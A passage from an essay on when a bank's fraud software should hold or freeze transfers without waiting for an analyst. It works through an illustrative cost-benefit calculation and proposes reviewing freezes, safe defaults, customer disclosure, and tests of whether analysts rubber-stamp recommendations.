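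A rough calculation shows when waiting for a person is worthwhile. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that an analyst with enough time would catch them all. Let *L* be the cost of a theft, *h* the harm of wrongly acting against an honest customer, and *f* the share of thefts that succeed while the bank waits for the analyst. Acting at once prevents losses of 970 × *f* × *L* but does harm of 30 × *h*, so waiting is worthwhile when the harm is greater than the losses.

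Suppose one theft in ten succeeds while the software waits for an analyst to approve a hold on the transfers. Holding them at once is then better unless a wrong hold does more than about three times as much harm as a theft. Delaying four transfers by an afternoon will rarely do that much harm, so the bank should remove the approval and let the software hold them. This comparison assumes a perfect analyst, and the case for removal is stronger if the analyst makes mistakes.

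The hold already protects most of the money, so perhaps only one theft in 200 succeeds while the bank waits for approval of a full freeze. Freezing at once is better only if a wrong freeze does less than about a sixth as much harm as a theft. A customer who can't pay the rent or buy food may well suffer more than that, so the bank should wait for a real approval.

These numbers are invented, and a bank would have to estimate its own. It also has to decide what happens to held transfers that nobody reviews. Releasing them could send the money to a thief permanently. The safer default is to cancel them, leave the money in the account and tell the customer, using contact details from before the new phone appeared. An honest customer can then send them again. A late rent payment could still cause trouble, so the bank should let customers confirm a transfer quickly.

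The bank should also tell customers that software places these holds, and in Europe the rules on automated decisions may apply to them.

Separating the actions also makes the analyst's job possible. Making a five-minute phone call for each of the 300 proposals in an hour would take 25 hours. If the hold is enough for 288 of them, one analyst can spend five minutes on each of the other 12. The analyst would see the evidence, write down a judgment, call the customer, and only then see whether the software recommends a freeze. If the analyst doesn't answer, the account stays open and the hold stays in place.

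Before launching the new screen, the bank should use it to show analysts recommendations known to be wrong, as Green's proposal would require, and repeat the test after each major update. If the analysts still approve nearly all of these recommendations, the bank should remove the "approve" button and either stop using full freezes or tell customers that software decides them.
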